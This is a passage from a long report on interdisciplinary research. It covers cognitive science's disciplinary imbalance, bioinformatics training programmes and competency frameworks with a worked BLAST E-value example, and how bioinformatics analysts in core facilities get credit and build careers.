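Gentner puts some of the blame on reviewers, who insisted that papers include experiments on people. This made it harder to publish a good computer simulation or an analysis of a large collection of texts. The reviewers were right that a model of how people think should be tested against evidence about people, but published data can often provide that evidence, and requiring a new experiment mostly keeps out researchers who don't have a psychology laboratory. Gentner also thinks the imbalance towards psychology reinforces itself, because reviewers find it easier to recognise excellent work in their own field. She wants every constituent discipline to have members on the review boards.

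Computer scientists also had their own society from around 1980, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and Schunn, Crowley and Okada think it probably drew them away from the journal. Later, many AI researchers took industry jobs on projects that, as Gentner notes, don't require them to think about the nature of cognition. *The Evolution of Citation Graphs in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traced AI papers' references back to the 1950s and found that citations of psychology had declined, while mathematics and computer science had come to dominate.

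Neuroscientists acquired their own funding and venues at the end of the 1980s. The James S. McDonnell Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts set up the McDonnell-Pew Program in Cognitive Neuroscience, which paid for research centres and training. The *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* started in 1989, and a separate society followed in the 1990s. A young researcher who scanned brains could now get a grant, publish and meet colleagues without the Cognitive Science Society. The timing fits the neuroscientists' absence from the journal *Cognitive Science*, although it doesn't prove that the new money caused it. *Cognitive Science* authors still cited neuroscience, and by 2005–2008 neuroscience journals formed the most distinct group in their reference lists.

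Anthropology had fewer researchers than psychology who could join cognitive science. Bender notes that the American Psychological Association has over 118,000 members and the American Anthropological Association about 10,000, few of whom study cognition. The society's annual conference is also expensive for anthropologists and is held at a bad time of year for them.

Editors can bring more anthropology into cognitive science by recruiting it. *Topics in Cognitive Science* published 42 themed collections in its first ten years, and its editors are supposed to seek work from outside the mainstream. Bender found that 12% of the contributions dealt with anthropology or culture, or used anthropological methods. Some of these came from one large collection on anthropology's place in the field, but anthropologists or their ideas also appeared in eleven collections on other subjects. By contrast,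 the editors of *Cognitive Science* mostly choose from unsolicited submissions, and anthropologists submit very little.

Núñez and colleagues offer a less practical explanation. They think the founding idea that thinking is computation suited cognitive psychology best, and the other disciplines lost interest in it. Even the word "cognitive" meant different things in different disciplines. In psychology it usually refers to treating the mind as an information processor, while "cognitive linguistics" is a school formed in opposition to Noam Chomsky's linguistics, one of the original foundations of cognitive science.

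Cooper's main worry is nearly the opposite, that cognitive scientists are using computational methods less. Both could be right. Anthropologists may have disliked the doctrine that the mind computes, while the best computational modelers found better places to publish.

### Whether merging was the aim

Gentner, Bender, Cooper and Schunn all accept that the disciplines are out of balance, and most of them think the imbalance does harm. Gentner believes psychology's dominance threatens the supply of new ideas, and she agrees "entirely" with Núñez and colleagues on this point. They disagree about whether the disciplines were ever supposed to merge.

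Gentner asked two of the founders whether they had expected the field to arrive at a single view. Don Norman, who helped start the society, the journal and the San Diego department, replied that he "did NOT believe that there would ever be a single coherent view". He said no discipline has one, and he couldn't imagine a theory that covered both the neurological basis of thought and the role of metaphor. Allan Collins said he hadn't considered the matter. He and his colleagues thought that AI, psychology and computational linguistics "were addressing related issues" and that a journal would be useful.

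These are memories from forty years later, and Gentner had sent both men the critical article along with her question. When Collins launched the journal in 1977, he called it "another trapping in the formation of a new discipline", which sounds more ambitious. San Diego's stated aim of unifying its research also suggests more ambition. But the 1978 report to the Sloan Foundation described a common research objective without calling for a common theory. The founders probably wanted different things, and some may not have thought about it much.

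The commentators defend the field in different ways. Cooper says that many early researchers never intended to form a single coherent field. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, say that the critics used the wrong criteria and that research and teaching are thriving. Goel (2019), however, writes in *A Cognitive Reformation* that the goal was to become interdisciplinary over time. Bender also accepts that the founders hoped for one well-integrated science of the mind, but she doubts that it would be an improvement, arguing that a subject as difficult as the mind needs several approaches.

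Much of the argument is about a standard that Núñez and colleagues took from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. He held that a successful research programme has a hard core of assumptions, which its researchers protect by adjusting less important hypotheses. When an astronomer finds a planet in the wrong place, for instance, she looks for an unseen planet before she gives up the law of gravity. In cognitive science, Núñez and colleagues say, researchers disputed the core assumptions. Some denied that thinking consists of manipulating symbols, and others argued that it depends on the body or the surroundings as much as on the brain.

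Cooper thinks Lakatos's standard is the wrong one for judging a whole discipline. Schunn objects that it comes from the history of physics and that psychology might fail it too, since psychologists have studied forgetting since 1880 and still disagree about its main cause. Gentner sees the attacks as a sign of health. The journal and the conference gave space to neural networks in the 1980s, and the dispute between their supporters and the defenders of symbols left cognitive scientists with a broader idea of what a mental representation could be. She compares the field to people with different native languages working on a common problem, who each learn one or two of the others' languages and don't expect a combined language to emerge.

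In a 2020 reply, Núñez and his co-authors said that cognitive science had started out multidisciplinary and never become interdisciplinary, a distinction they considered crucial. They again pointed to the imbalance, the missing conceptual core and the inconsistent curricula.

This description seems right, and it is close to Gentner's multilingual group. Whether it amounts to failure depends on what the field was for, and the founders' statements don't settle that. The curriculum is a harder problem for the field's defenders, whatever the founders intended. A research field can do well without an agreed core, but students who pay for a degree need some idea of what it will teach them.

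### What psychology and computer science took from each other

A field can fail to merge and still change the disciplines around it. Gentner says that cognitive science has "massively influenced" psychology, where researchers can now propose theories of internal mental structures and build detailed computational models of them. Leydesdorff and Goldstone similarly suggest that the journal drifted back towards psychology partly because psychology had become more open to outside ideas. If so, some of the apparent absorption in the citation counts reflects cognitive science's success in influencing psychology. Robert Goldstone, a former editor of the journal, is more worried in *Becoming cognitive science*, where he describes the enterprise as fragile, perhaps inherently unstable, and under threat of absorption into psychology.

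The best evidence on methods is older. Schunn, Crowley and Okada (1998), in *The Growth of Multidisciplinarity in the Cognitive Science Society*, sorted 221 articles published between 1977 and 1995 by method. About half used only an experiment or only a simulation. But between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s, the share that combined the two, or simulated the results of a published experiment, almost doubled. The leading AI journals published no experiments on people, and the leading cognitive psychology journals published few simulations, so the journal *Cognitive Science* was publishing work that was rare in both fields.

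Schunn and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to people who had co-written papers for the society's 1995 conference, and received answers about 56 of those papers. People who worked with someone from another discipline did not rate their projects as more successful. However, they more often said that their co-authors came up with alternative hypotheses and that they worked as equals, even when one was a professor and the other a student. The survey covered only projects that reached a conference, so it may make collaboration look easier than it is.

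Mixed teams were hardly more likely than single authors to mix methods in a paper. Some individuals had evidently learned to do both kinds of work, but what they learned depended on their original field. Psychologists were writing their own simulations. Computer scientists were trying to reproduce psychologists' data with their programs, but were not yet running their own experiments.

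## Bioinformatics: teaching computing to biologists and biology to programmers

In the late 1990s a typical gene laboratory could produce 100 terabytes of data a year, and few biologists had the computing skills to explore it. In *Bioinformatics*, the economists Stephan and Black measured the demand for people with those skills by counting job advertisements in the journal *Science*. They found 209 positions in 1996 and 354 in 1997, and nearly two thirds of the advertisers were firms. Yet the United States had only nine doctoral programmes in bioinformatics, compared with about 194 in biochemistry and molecular biology.

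Firms also hired people who might have taught the next generation. SmithKline Beecham, a drug company, hired David Searls from the University of Pennsylvania and Randall Smith from Baylor College of Medicine, where the programme reportedly struggled after he left. Stephan and Black asked training programmes where their students had gone. Of the 53 people reported to have found jobs in roughly a year, seven had gone to academic institutions.

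A new doctoral programme takes years to produce its first graduate. Retraining someone who already has a doctorate is faster, and several funders tried that first.

### The Sloan–DOE fellowships

From 1995 the Sloan Foundation joined the US Department of Energy (DOE) in offering up to ten postdoctoral fellowships a year in computational molecular biology. The foundation had earlier paid for research centres in cognitive science, and the DOE was one of the agencies running the Human Genome Project. *Catalyzing career transitions to computational molecular biology*, a notice from the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr), invited applications for the fifth round from physics, mathematics, computer science, chemistry, engineering and related fields. Applicants had to be US citizens or permanent residents. Fellows could spend up to two years in a suitable molecular biology department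 or laboratory of their choice in the United States or Canada.

Each fellowship was worth $100,000 over two years, which had to cover the fellow's stipend and benefits, research expenses and the host institution's overheads. The Sloan Foundation's *1999 Annual Report* lists that year's nine fellows. Four had doctorates in some branch of physics. The others came from mathematics, computer science, computational science, mechanical engineering and, in one case, the ecological genetics of marine organisms. Three went to the University of Washington, and the rest to places such as Stanford, Yale and Harvard Medical School. Orly Alter, an applied physicist, joined the geneticist David Botstein at Stanford to develop tools for analysing gene activity across whole genomes.

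Sloan described the fellowship as an intensive experience in a molecular biology laboratory, but some fellows may have seen few experiments. For example, Tom Hagedorn, a mathematician, went to Montreal to work on the geometry of evolutionary trees with David Sankoff, another mathematician.

The mix of fellows had changed by 2001. *Winners of Sloan Postdoctoral Fellowships Announced* (Human Genome News, 2001) lists six winners, three of whom had doctorates in biochemistry, biology or population genetics, so the fellowships were also helping biologists move into computing. At least one Sloan–DOE fellow needed little retraining, having already had a background in both computer science and molecular biology, according to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research awards. The fellow's next award was meant to lead to a faculty post.

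Stephan and Black doubted that conversion would solve the shortage. Computer scientists had little financial reason to convert, because in 1995 the median salary one or two years after a doctorate was $54,000 in computer and information sciences and about $30,000 in the life sciences. A Sloan–DOE fellowship was worth $50,000 a year before the host deducted overheads. Only one of the fifteen fellows in the 1999 and 2001 lists had a doctorate in computer science, which fits the argument, though fifteen is a small number.

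Many biologists, by contrast, wanted to move into computational biology, but few had the mathematics. When the University of Pennsylvania advertised two postdoctoral places in the field, more than 200 people applied and fewer than a handful qualified. Stephan and Black found that none of the five highly rated biology departments they checked formally required mathematics for entry to its graduate programme. They concluded that universities should recruit people earlier, as Pennsylvania was starting to do with undergraduate and master's programmes.

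### The NIH report and Altman's curriculum

In June 1999 a working group told the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, that biomedicine needed far more computing. McManus's *Director's Advisors Bat 6 for 7* quotes Botstein, the group's co-chair, as saying that "training is the most important unmet need". He wanted a new field whose members were as professional in computing as in biology.

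The working group mainly proposed that NIH set up five to twenty National Programs of Excellence in Biomedical Computing to do research, build tools and train people. It also wanted a programme for storing and curating biological data, more grants for people who invent and refine computing tools, and more computing capacity. The report gave no dollar figure, but Botstein told reporters that the group was talking about neither tens of millions of dollars nor billions, according to Nextgov's *Group* (1999).

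Ten months later, NIH's plan, *Recommendations of The Biomedical Information Science and Technology Initiative Implementation Group* (2000), questioned whether all the potential hosts were ready to run such a centre. It proposed starting with planning grants of up to three years, so that biologists and computer scientists could form teams, begin some joint research and plan their training.

Stephan and Black had warned that money for training might not be enough. Setting up a programme takes a group of professors, who each worry mostly about winning the next research grant. NIH was supporting more than 25,000 research grants a year, but only 96 of its standard grants to individual investigators listed "computational" and "biology" among their keywords. More research grants in the area would give professors a reason to recruit students into it. The working group's call for grants to toolmakers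 might therefore have helped training as much as the centres did.

In 1998, Russ Altman of Stanford published a two-page proposal, "A curriculum for bioinformatics: The time is ripe", which defined five broad areas of competency and listed key technologies. Altman also chaired a committee that advised the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of NIH that funds much of its basic research, on what a training programme should contain.

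The committee wanted to train people who would think of themselves first as computational biologists. It recommended grants to institutions for doctoral students, since it doubted that adding money to existing programmes would generally be enough. It also told universities not to combine the full requirements of biology and computer science, but to decide which parts of each subject mattered and drop some of the rest. San Diego's joint doctorate in cognitive science took roughly the approach the committee warned against, adding to a home department's full requirements. The committee admitted that choosing what to drop was hard, and expected that students might at first take longer than usual to finish.

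Each programme would have to show how a student with a good biology degree and a student with a good degree in mathematics or computer science could each complete it. Biologists might spend time in computing laboratories and programmers in biology laboratories. The committee wanted students to see daily life in the other field's laboratories and to learn what is peculiar about biological data before applying computing techniques to them. A programmer who has watched a sequencing run go wrong, for example, is less likely to treat every letter in a database as correct. The second aim is close to what this report calls methodological exchange.

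The committee also wanted some places open to postdoctoral researchers who were strong in one discipline and needed courses in the other. It thought a doctoral programme could support this retraining, because these researchers could sit in on existing courses.

### From job advertisements to core competencies

Fifteen years later, universities had many programmes but agreed little about what to teach. A task force of the International Society for Computational Biology (ISCB), the field's main scholarly society, tried to write a common standard. *Bioinformatics Curriculum Guidelines* (Welch, Lewitter and colleagues, 2014) describes how the task force gathered evidence from employers and courses.

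The task force first asked directors of bioinformatics core facilities what skills their staff needed and what recent recruits lacked. Twenty-nine replied, most of them in the United States and Canada. Recruits with bachelor's degrees tended to lack biology and statistics, and those with master's degrees often had little experience of analysing real biological data. Recruits with doctorates most often lacked skills in communicating, synthesising information, finishing projects and leading others.

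Next, the task force read 75 of the 130 job advertisements posted on the society's website over four months. Employers wanted programming, statistics and detailed knowledge of molecular biology, often all in the same person.

The survey of courses was less successful. Members found 166 degree and certificate programmes with bioinformatics or a similar term in their names, but requirements varied so much that members struggled to catalogue even one programme. Courses called "Bioinformatics I" at two universities might cover different material. The standard drew more on what employers wanted than on what universities taught. Welch and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small and not random.

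The first version listed 14 competencies, and the task force marked each as necessary or not for three roles. Users, such as laboratory biologists or doctors, look things up in databases and run existing tools. Scientists are biologists who use computational methods to study living systems, and engineers create the methods and software. Users needed nine of the competencies, scientists eleven and engineers all 14, including the ability to design software.

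Yes-or-no marks are not much use for planning a course. All three roles needed to use current tools, for example, but a doctor and a software engineer don't need the same course on them. Mulder, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *The development and application of bioinformatics core competencies to improve bioinformatics training*, describe how the society revised the list in workshops. Participants spent much of the early sessions arguing about what a user was and how a scientist differed from an engineer, so the task force replaced the three roles with more specific ones, such as physician, discovery biologist and software developer. It removed overlapping competencies, which left 16. It also tried scoring each one from 1 to 4, but people found the numbers ambiguous.

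The task force finally settled on Bloom's taxonomy, a scale that teachers use to describe how well someone has learned something. Its six levels are knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. Some entries were still too vague to help. For example, a laboratory technician's understanding of the technologies that generate biological data could be anywhere on the scale, from "knowledge" to "evaluation".

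*The ISCB competency framework v. 3* (Brooksbank, Brazas and colleagues, 2024) fixed this by setting one minimum level for each competency in each role. It also reduced the list to 13 competencies and broke each into the knowledge, skills and attitudes it requires. Here are four of the competencies for roles that correspond to the original user, scientist and engineer.

| Competency | Physician | Discovery biologist | Software developer |
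|---|---|---|---|
| Work at depth in an area of life science | Application | Evaluation | Comprehension |
| Use suitable data science methods | Knowledge | Application | Application |
| Make appropriate use of bioinformatics tools | Comprehension | Application | Evaluation |
| Use scripting and programming languages | Not needed | Knowledge | Evaluation |

### One competency in three roles

Take the third row, on using tools. BLAST is a widely used program that searches a database for sequences similar to one the user supplies. With each match it gives an E-value, the number of matches at least that good that one would expect by chance. Roughly,

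E = m × n / 2^S

where m is the length of the user's sequence, n is the total length of the database and S is the score of the match, measured in bits. Suppose a protein sequence 200 letters long matches another with a score of 40. If the database contains a billion letters, E is about 0.18. In a database of a million letters, roughly the size of one bacterium's full set of proteins, the same match has an E-value of about 0.00018.

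A physician working at the level of comprehension should be able to explain that a match with an E-value of 0.18 could easily be a coincidence, but she doesn't have to run the search.

The discovery biologist chooses a database, runs the search and decides which matches to follow up in the laboratory. If he searches his own small database and then a large public one, he has to know that he can't compare the E-values directly. Welch and colleagues use this problem to argue that even people who only use tools need some idea of the assumptions behind them.

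A software developer needs to reach the level of evaluation, which means judging whether BLAST is the right tool. The E-value formula relies on a statistical model of unrelated sequences. If a database is full of repetitive sequences, the model may fit badly and the E-values may mislead everyone who uses the developer's software. She should be able to spot this and defend a different choice.

The levels are the judgments of experienced people, typically five or more in related jobs for each role. The task force had not repeated its survey of job advertisements since the first version, and Brooksbank and colleagues had not yet asked people who used the framework to retrain whether it had helped. Still, the Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana designed a master's degree around the framework, and the University of New South Wales compared its existing courses with the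 list and revised some of them to fill the gaps. These examples show that the framework is a useful checklist, but we don't know from them whether the graduates do better work.

### Who teaches the biologists

Most biology students never take a bioinformatics degree, so any computing they learn has to come from their biology teachers. *Bioinformatics core competencies for undergraduate life sciences education* (2018) reports a survey of 1,260 biology faculty across all fifty US states. The faculty strongly agreed that life sciences undergraduates need bioinformatics.

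*Barriers to integration of bioinformatics into undergraduate life sciences education* (Williams, Drew and colleagues, 2019) analysed what life sciences teachers wrote about the obstacles to teaching bioinformatics. They most often mentioned their own lack of expertise or training. Many also said that the curriculum was already full, or that students arrived without the necessary background or weren't interested. Teachers who had earned their doctorates most recently reported the most preparation in bioinformatics but were the least likely to teach it. Perhaps they had less say over the curriculum. If so, waiting for better-trained teachers to replace the older generation would be a slow way to change what students learn.

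People who cared about bioinformatics were probably more likely to answer the survey, so the agreement about its importance may be overstated. This bias is less likely to have exaggerated the obstacles, since keen teachers presumably have more training than average. *Community development, implementation, and assessment*, a 2021 paper on a ready-made lesson about comparing sequences, also lists untrained instructors as a barrier, and a shortage of materials that teachers can use without much adaptation as another.

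AI systems that write analysis code remove one of the obstacles, because a student can now get a working script without knowing how to program. Version 3 of the framework already required little programming of discovery biologists. In 2018 they had to be able to apply scripting skills, but by 2024 the minimum was "knowledge", the lowest level, though some of that drop may come from the decision to list minimum levels. The minimum for preparing biological data for analysis, which includes knowing where errors come from, was "evaluation", the highest level. An AI system can write a BLAST search in seconds, but someone still has to notice if the resulting table mixes E-values from databases of different sizes.

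Brooksbank and colleagues thought it would be useful to hear from people who had changed jobs as large language models spread through the field. The society's extension for core facility staff, *Competencies for bioinformatics core facility scientists* (Lloret-Llinares, Carvajal-López and colleagues, 2025), bears on the question only indirectly. It added six competencies, including finding out what users need, managing projects and training others. None is about writing code. They are closer to the skills that directors in 2014 had found missing in new recruits with doctorates, well before AI could write much of the analysis.

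### Sloan's two ways of building a field

In cognitive science, Sloan mostly paid universities to set up centres and programmes, whereas the Sloan–DOE fellowships paid individuals to change fields. A fellow needed only one willing host, but a new bioinformatics programme usually needed several departments, often in different colleges, to agree on who would teach, who would get the new posts and who would decide promotions. Fellows could also take their training to later jobs. But a fellowship doesn't create a course for other students, and ten fellows a year could not have taught the country's biology undergraduates.

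In 2002 the Sloan Foundation added a separate set of fellowships in computational and evolutionary molecular biology for early-career researchers. *The Conclusion of the Sloan Research Fellowships* (2020) explains that the foundation was ending these fellowships because they had fulfilled their purpose. Sloan believed that first-rate research in molecular or evolutionary biology that did not use computing had become hard to find, and that computing had become an integral part of mainstream training. The claim about training is hard to reconcile with what biology teachers had said a year or two earlier. It may be true of doctoral students in leading laboratories and much less true of undergraduates.

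Cognitive science has had no comparable success, since AI researchers largely left and few universities created departments. But we can't credit the difference to the fellowships, because biologists had more data than they could read and drug companies were offering high salaries to anyone who could help. Nothing similar pushed anthropologists and computer scientists together. NIH, the National Science Foundation and other foundations were also paying for bioinformatics training, so Sloan's share of the effect would be hard to isolate even with good records of every fellow's career.

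Sloan also used more than one method in each field. In 1999 it gave Rutgers University $361,778, more than the cost of three fellowships, for a programme of workshops and visits that brought mathematicians and computer scientists together with biologists. In cognitive science, some of its money helped bring junior researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton to San Diego, much as a conversion fellowship would have.

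The comparison at least shows that a funder can start moving people between fields before universities have agreed on a degree. To find out how much the fellowships added, someone would have to check how many applicants who narrowly missed one moved into biology anyway. Some scientists moved by other routes, such as the physicist who headed Merck's computational biology programme by 1999.

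## Bioinformatics: who gets credit for work between two fields

The new fellowships and degrees trained people to analyse biological data, and biologists soon depended on them. Universities were slower to find a place for them. Bartlett, Penders and Lewis (2017), in *Bioinformatics: indispensable, yet hidden in plain sight?*, describe a field that is central to how biologists produce knowledge but "often institutionally peripheral".

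They attribute this partly to biologists' power. Biologists run the experiments that turn tissue into data, so analysts have nothing to work on without them, and biologists tend to claim the most prestigious author positions on the resulting papers. The other reason is that good analysis is easy to overlook, because once a program works reliably, people treat it as a black box and stop thinking about the expertise that went into it.

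Their article sums up a decade of their own research, and much of the British evidence comes from one survey and a set of interviews.

### A survey of British bioinformaticians

*Generations of interdisciplinarity in bioinformatics* (Bartlett, Lewis and Williams, 2016) reports a survey, carried out in 2010 and 2011, of people working in or around the field at British research universities. Its 38 questions covered their background and training, the status of the field, credit and collaboration. Of the roughly 1,000 people invited, 326 replied. About 60% of them said that bioinformatics was among the disciplines that best described their work, but only a fifth worked in a department or centre that focused on it, so most presumably had bosses from another field.

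47.6% of respondents agreed that bioinformatics is a distinct discipline, and 27.3% disagreed. The paper gives the same two percentages for the statement "Bioinformatics is a service", which may be a coincidence or an error. The two statements aren't opposites, and someone can agree that the field is a service while wishing it weren't.

The survey allows only a rough, indirect comparison between people who moved into bioinformatics and people who trained in it, using either the year of their first degree or the disciplines they chose to describe their work. Compared with people who graduated before 1990, those who graduated during the Human Genome Project had about a quarter lower odds of seeing bioinformatics as a service, and later graduates had about a third lower odds. But only 33 respondents were in the youngest group, and neither difference would be statistically significant at the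 usual 5% level on a two-sided test.

Differences between disciplines were clearer. The odds of calling bioinformatics a discipline were about a third lower among people who described their work as biology, and the odds of calling it a service were about 40% lower among people who described their work as bioinformatics. Junior staff were also more likely to see bioinformatics as a discipline. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that biologists see computing as one more technique, and anyone who specialises in a single technique as a technician. A younger researcher who has only worked in bioinformatics has more reason to think of it as a discipline.

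Respondents chose whether to take part, so people with a grievance may be overrepresented. A quarter of the respondents were professors, which suggests that the field's low status didn't keep everyone out of senior posts.

### What each side counts as good work

*Hidden in the Middle* (Lewis, Bartlett and Atkinson, 2016) combined the survey's written comments with 31 interviews at five British universities. One interviewee, who managed research funding, explained that biologists get credit for first-author papers in journals, while computer scientists get it for conference papers and invited talks. Bioinformaticians judge themselves by the software they release. So if the head of a biology department hires a mixed team, half of the team will produce work that the department's biologists regard as "completely worthless".

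They also disagreed about what research is for. A biology lecturer complained that computer scientists turn up with a "pet technique" they have worked on for ten years and look for a problem to apply it to, whether or not anything useful comes out. A retired mathematics professor complained that medical researchers think they have a lot of data when they have a few samples with a huge number of measurements on each. With that many measurements, some will appear to predict a disease by chance. He also said they believe in data mining "without proper validation".

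People who work between the two fields need to take both complaints seriously, because each is about a missing check. An analysis can be statistically sound but reveal nothing about biology, or it can suggest a plausible biological explanation that doesn't hold up in the next set of samples. But colleagues don't necessarily admire someone who can guard against both problems. A reader in computer science said people assume that anyone who works across disciplines isn't doing real computer science or real biology. A data curator whose computational work had led to several papers in *Nature* and *Science* was still told to do "real experiments".

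The survey asked people to name the challenges facing the field, so the answers were bound to include complaints. Most of Lewis and colleagues' respondents worked in bioinformatics, and the biologists they worked with might describe the collaborations differently.

### The middle of the author list

The first author of a biology paper has usually done most of the work, and the last author usually heads the laboratory. An analyst in a core facility may work on many papers a year without leading any, so her name tends to appear in the middle. Respondents to the British survey said that promotion panels and the national research assessment looked only at first and last authors. Some analysts aren't listed as authors at all. One said that the researchers he or she worked for "forget" these contributions and act surprisingly dumb when reminded.

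This also happens outside bioinformatics. In *A survey of research quality in core facilities*, Kos-Braun, Gerlach and Pitzer (2020) received replies from 253 European facilities of all kinds, most often microscopy, and found that facility staff are not authors on most of the publications they contribute to.

The University of Virginia's *How To Acknowledge Core* tells researchers to invite its bioinformatics staff to be authors if they made a key contribution, such as designing the experiment or writing a custom analysis, and says that paying for the work is no substitute. According to the ISCB, laboratories often choose to get the analysis free and make the analysts authors. That gets the analysts' names on papers, but it comes close to trading authorship for free work, and it doesn't move them to the front of the author list.

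An analyst could move out of the middle of the author list by leading her own projects, if she had the money. *A field guide to cultivating computational biology* (Way, Greene and colleagues, 2021) describes one computational laboratory whose collaborators had promised it a share of their grants. Once the grants were awarded, the collaborators cut the laboratory's share entirely in a third of them and by an average of 90% in another third.

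### One paper and two promotion committees

In an invented case, a cancer laboratory has tumour samples from 40 patients, half of whom responded to a drug. It asks a core facility which genes were more active in the responders, and the first analysis lists 300. Then the analyst notices that the laboratory processed all the responders' samples in March and all the others in June.

A new batch of chemicals could have produced much the same list. No statistical correction can rule this out, because the month and the response to the drug always go together. She persuades the laboratory to process leftover tissue from both groups on the same days, and the new list has 12 genes. She also writes a program that looks for this mistake in other datasets, and 200 laboratories download it.

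The paper appears in a good biology journal with nine authors, and she is the fifth.

When a bioinformatician applies for promotion in biology, the committee looks for papers on which she is first or last author. Instead it finds her as a middle author on papers about cancer, heart disease and yeast, and can't work out what her own biological question is. The program she wrote looks to the committee like a convenience for other people's research. A computer science committee would look for new methods presented at selective conferences. It would find decades-old statistical methods in a journal its members don't read, and a simple program.

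Way and colleagues write that wet-laboratory biologists can be quick to dismiss people without a single driving question, and that computational scientists can dismiss work as too applied. In this case, each committee has applied its own standards correctly. But without the analyst, the laboratory would have published 300 genes, most of them probably meaningless, and her place in the author list doesn't show that.

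Sharing first authorship with the student who ran the experiments might not have helped our analyst much. Way and colleagues quote a reviewer who complained of seeing no recent first-author papers while acknowledging that several were "starred" as joint first. In *Ten Simple Rules for Getting Ahead as a Computational Biologist in Academia*, Bourne (2011) draws on experience of promotion committees and advises candidates to teach the members what they should value. Our analyst could add a sentence about March and June to her CV. This seems like good advice, but it leaves the candidate to make up for the committee's ignorance.

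### In defence of core facilities

Few laboratories need a full-time expert in every kind of analysis. Lewitter, Rebhan and colleagues (2009) argue in *The Need for Centralization of Computational Biology Resources* that a central group can supply expertise that individual laboratories lack. Such a group can also spread good habits, because an analyst who has seen one laboratory mistake differences caused by processing dates for real results will look for the same error in others.

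Some of these habits have spread beyond one university. *The Glue of Genomics*, published by Technology Networks, recounts how the nf-core project began at Sweden's National Genomics Infrastructure, which created standards for analysis pipelines, the chains of programs that turn raw data into results. Bioinformaticians at other facilities now contribute, mostly as volunteers. A professor who needed first-author papers might not have had time for this work.

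Some people also prefer this kind of work. A doctoral student told Bartlett and colleagues that advising and teaching biologists was preferable to sitting "nine to five with all the data sets". The work isn't necessarily repetitive, either. Sufi (2015), in *Applied bioinformaticians are a type of Research Software Engineer*, highlights a description of these analysts' problems as "routinely unique". According to Bartlett, Penders and Lewis, some of the field's founders want it to remain a tool of the life sciences rather than become a separate discipline.

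Core facilities can offer careers. *Community-Based Professional Development in Core Facilities* (2026) describes people who start as technicians and end up running a facility or a group of them. This path suits people who want to manage. In *The two cultures of bioinformatics*, Bayer points out that university careers outside the academic track generally lead into management, whereas large technology companies let engineers advance without becoming managers.

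### Remedies, and whether they changed careers

One remedy is to pay these scientists directly. The US National Cancer Institute runs a Research Specialist Award for people who are vital to cancer research but don't lead their own laboratories, including data scientists and managers of core facilities. It provides up to five years of salary, so their jobs don't depend entirely on other people's grants. By 2018, more than 50 people held the award.

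In a testimonial on the NCI's website, Elizabeth Bartom of Northwestern University says that researchers often want a quick answer to one question, and that the award gave her the independence to insist on first building a system that could answer many. She says scientists across the university now use it. Another recipient wrote that she worries less about job security and has more time to do research and publish it. However, a funder is unlikely to feature people whose careers stalled, and testimonials don't show what happened to similar scientists who applied and were turned down.

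Other remedies change what counts as an achievement. The US National Institutes of Health revised the short CV that applicants submit to explicitly invite them to list software. Listing software helps only if others can see how widely scientists use it, and many scientists name a program without citing it, so those mentions don't show up in citation counts. Since 2021 the Australian Research Council has given applicants 500 words to explain how their discipline judges research. Way and colleagues also suggest that journals could name one corresponding author for the experiments and another for the bioinformatics. A statement of who did what would have let our analyst record that she found the flaw in the design, but a committee would still have to read it and value that contribution.

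There is little evidence that any of this has changed careers on a large scale. Lloret-Llinares and colleagues (2025) wrote that bioinformatics core facilities still had "no well-defined career path", and proposed four job profiles, from entry-level scientist to manager. *Making the invisible visible* (Thompson, Bischof and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys of imaging staff in 43 countries, with more than 620 responses in total. Respondents linked lack of recognition to poor career prospects. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the two reinforce each other, because staff who get little credit have less leverage, which keeps their careers fragile.

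Global BioImaging, the network behind those surveys, has also evaluated a programme in which the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, an American philanthropy, funds imaging scientists. Reis, Bischof and colleagues (2026) stress the importance of investing in such people, as one would expect from a network of imaging facilities. These complaints persist fifteen years after the British survey, which suggests that the remedies haven't reached most of the people they were meant for, though they may have worked well for those they did reach.

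### Colleagues and services

If the cancer laboratory had talked to the analyst in February, she would have told it to mix responders and non-responders on each processing day, at no extra cost. Instead, it sent her a finished question, and she could easily have sent back a misleading list of 300 genes even though her arithmetic was right.

Lewitter and Rebhan (2009), in *Establishing a Successful Bioinformatics Core Facility Team*, say that a biologist's original request is often the start of a discussion that leads to a better way of tackling the underlying problem. They want staff to spend 20% to 40% of their time developing their own areas of expertise. In a mature facility, biologists begin to ask for the analysts' help when designing a project, and many bioinformaticians find that this is the job they always wanted. Other facilities get stuck in "firefighting mode", with too many urgent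 requests to do any of them well, and struggle to keep good people.

*Ten simple rules for providing bioinformatics support within a hospital* takes the opposite view, reminding analysts that their facility exists to support the doctors "and not vice versa". This is reasonable for a hospital, which employs doctors to treat patients and not to further an analyst's career. But someone needs to tell a doctor when a study is badly designed, and a deferential analyst may not.

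Facility staff who speak up may still be ignored. Kos-Braun and colleagues asked facilities where researchers run the equipment themselves how often those researchers used the advice they were given. About half answered "rarely" or "sometimes". One respondent described scientists choosing the wrong statistical test "because it gives them the answer they were after". Fewer than a fifth of users at these facilities regularly contacted them before publishing, although 91% of all the facilities surveyed thought their involvement at that stage would improve the published data. The survey didn't include the researchers who ignored the advice, and they might give a different account. Most facilities also said they weren't responsible for the quality of the data, which weakens their claim to authorship.

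Methodological exchange succeeds if the laboratory mixes its samples next time without being told. A colleague who explains the problem while the experiment is being planned has a good chance of changing the laboratory's habit, and she may learn from the biologists how samples go wrong. A service that sends back a corrected list probably won't change it. Bartlett, Penders and Lewis see bioinformaticians increasingly helping to design experiments, though credit for this work lags well behind.

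A service can still change practice if it has the authority to refuse work. Kos-Braun and colleagues recommend that facilities reject badly designed projects and, in most cases, poor samples. Researchers who have to mix their samples before the facility will accept them will soon learn to do so, whether or not they see the analyst as an equal. But the analyst will find it hard to turn away people whose fees pay her salary and who decide whether her name goes on the paper.

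## Bioinformatics: shared tools and blind prediction tests

An analyst in a core facility changes habits one laboratory at a time. Bioinformaticians also found ways to influence thousands of laboratories without working in them. They built statistical checks into free software, journals required authors to share their data, and protein modelers agreed to make predictions without seeing the answers.

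### The chance baseline in BLAST

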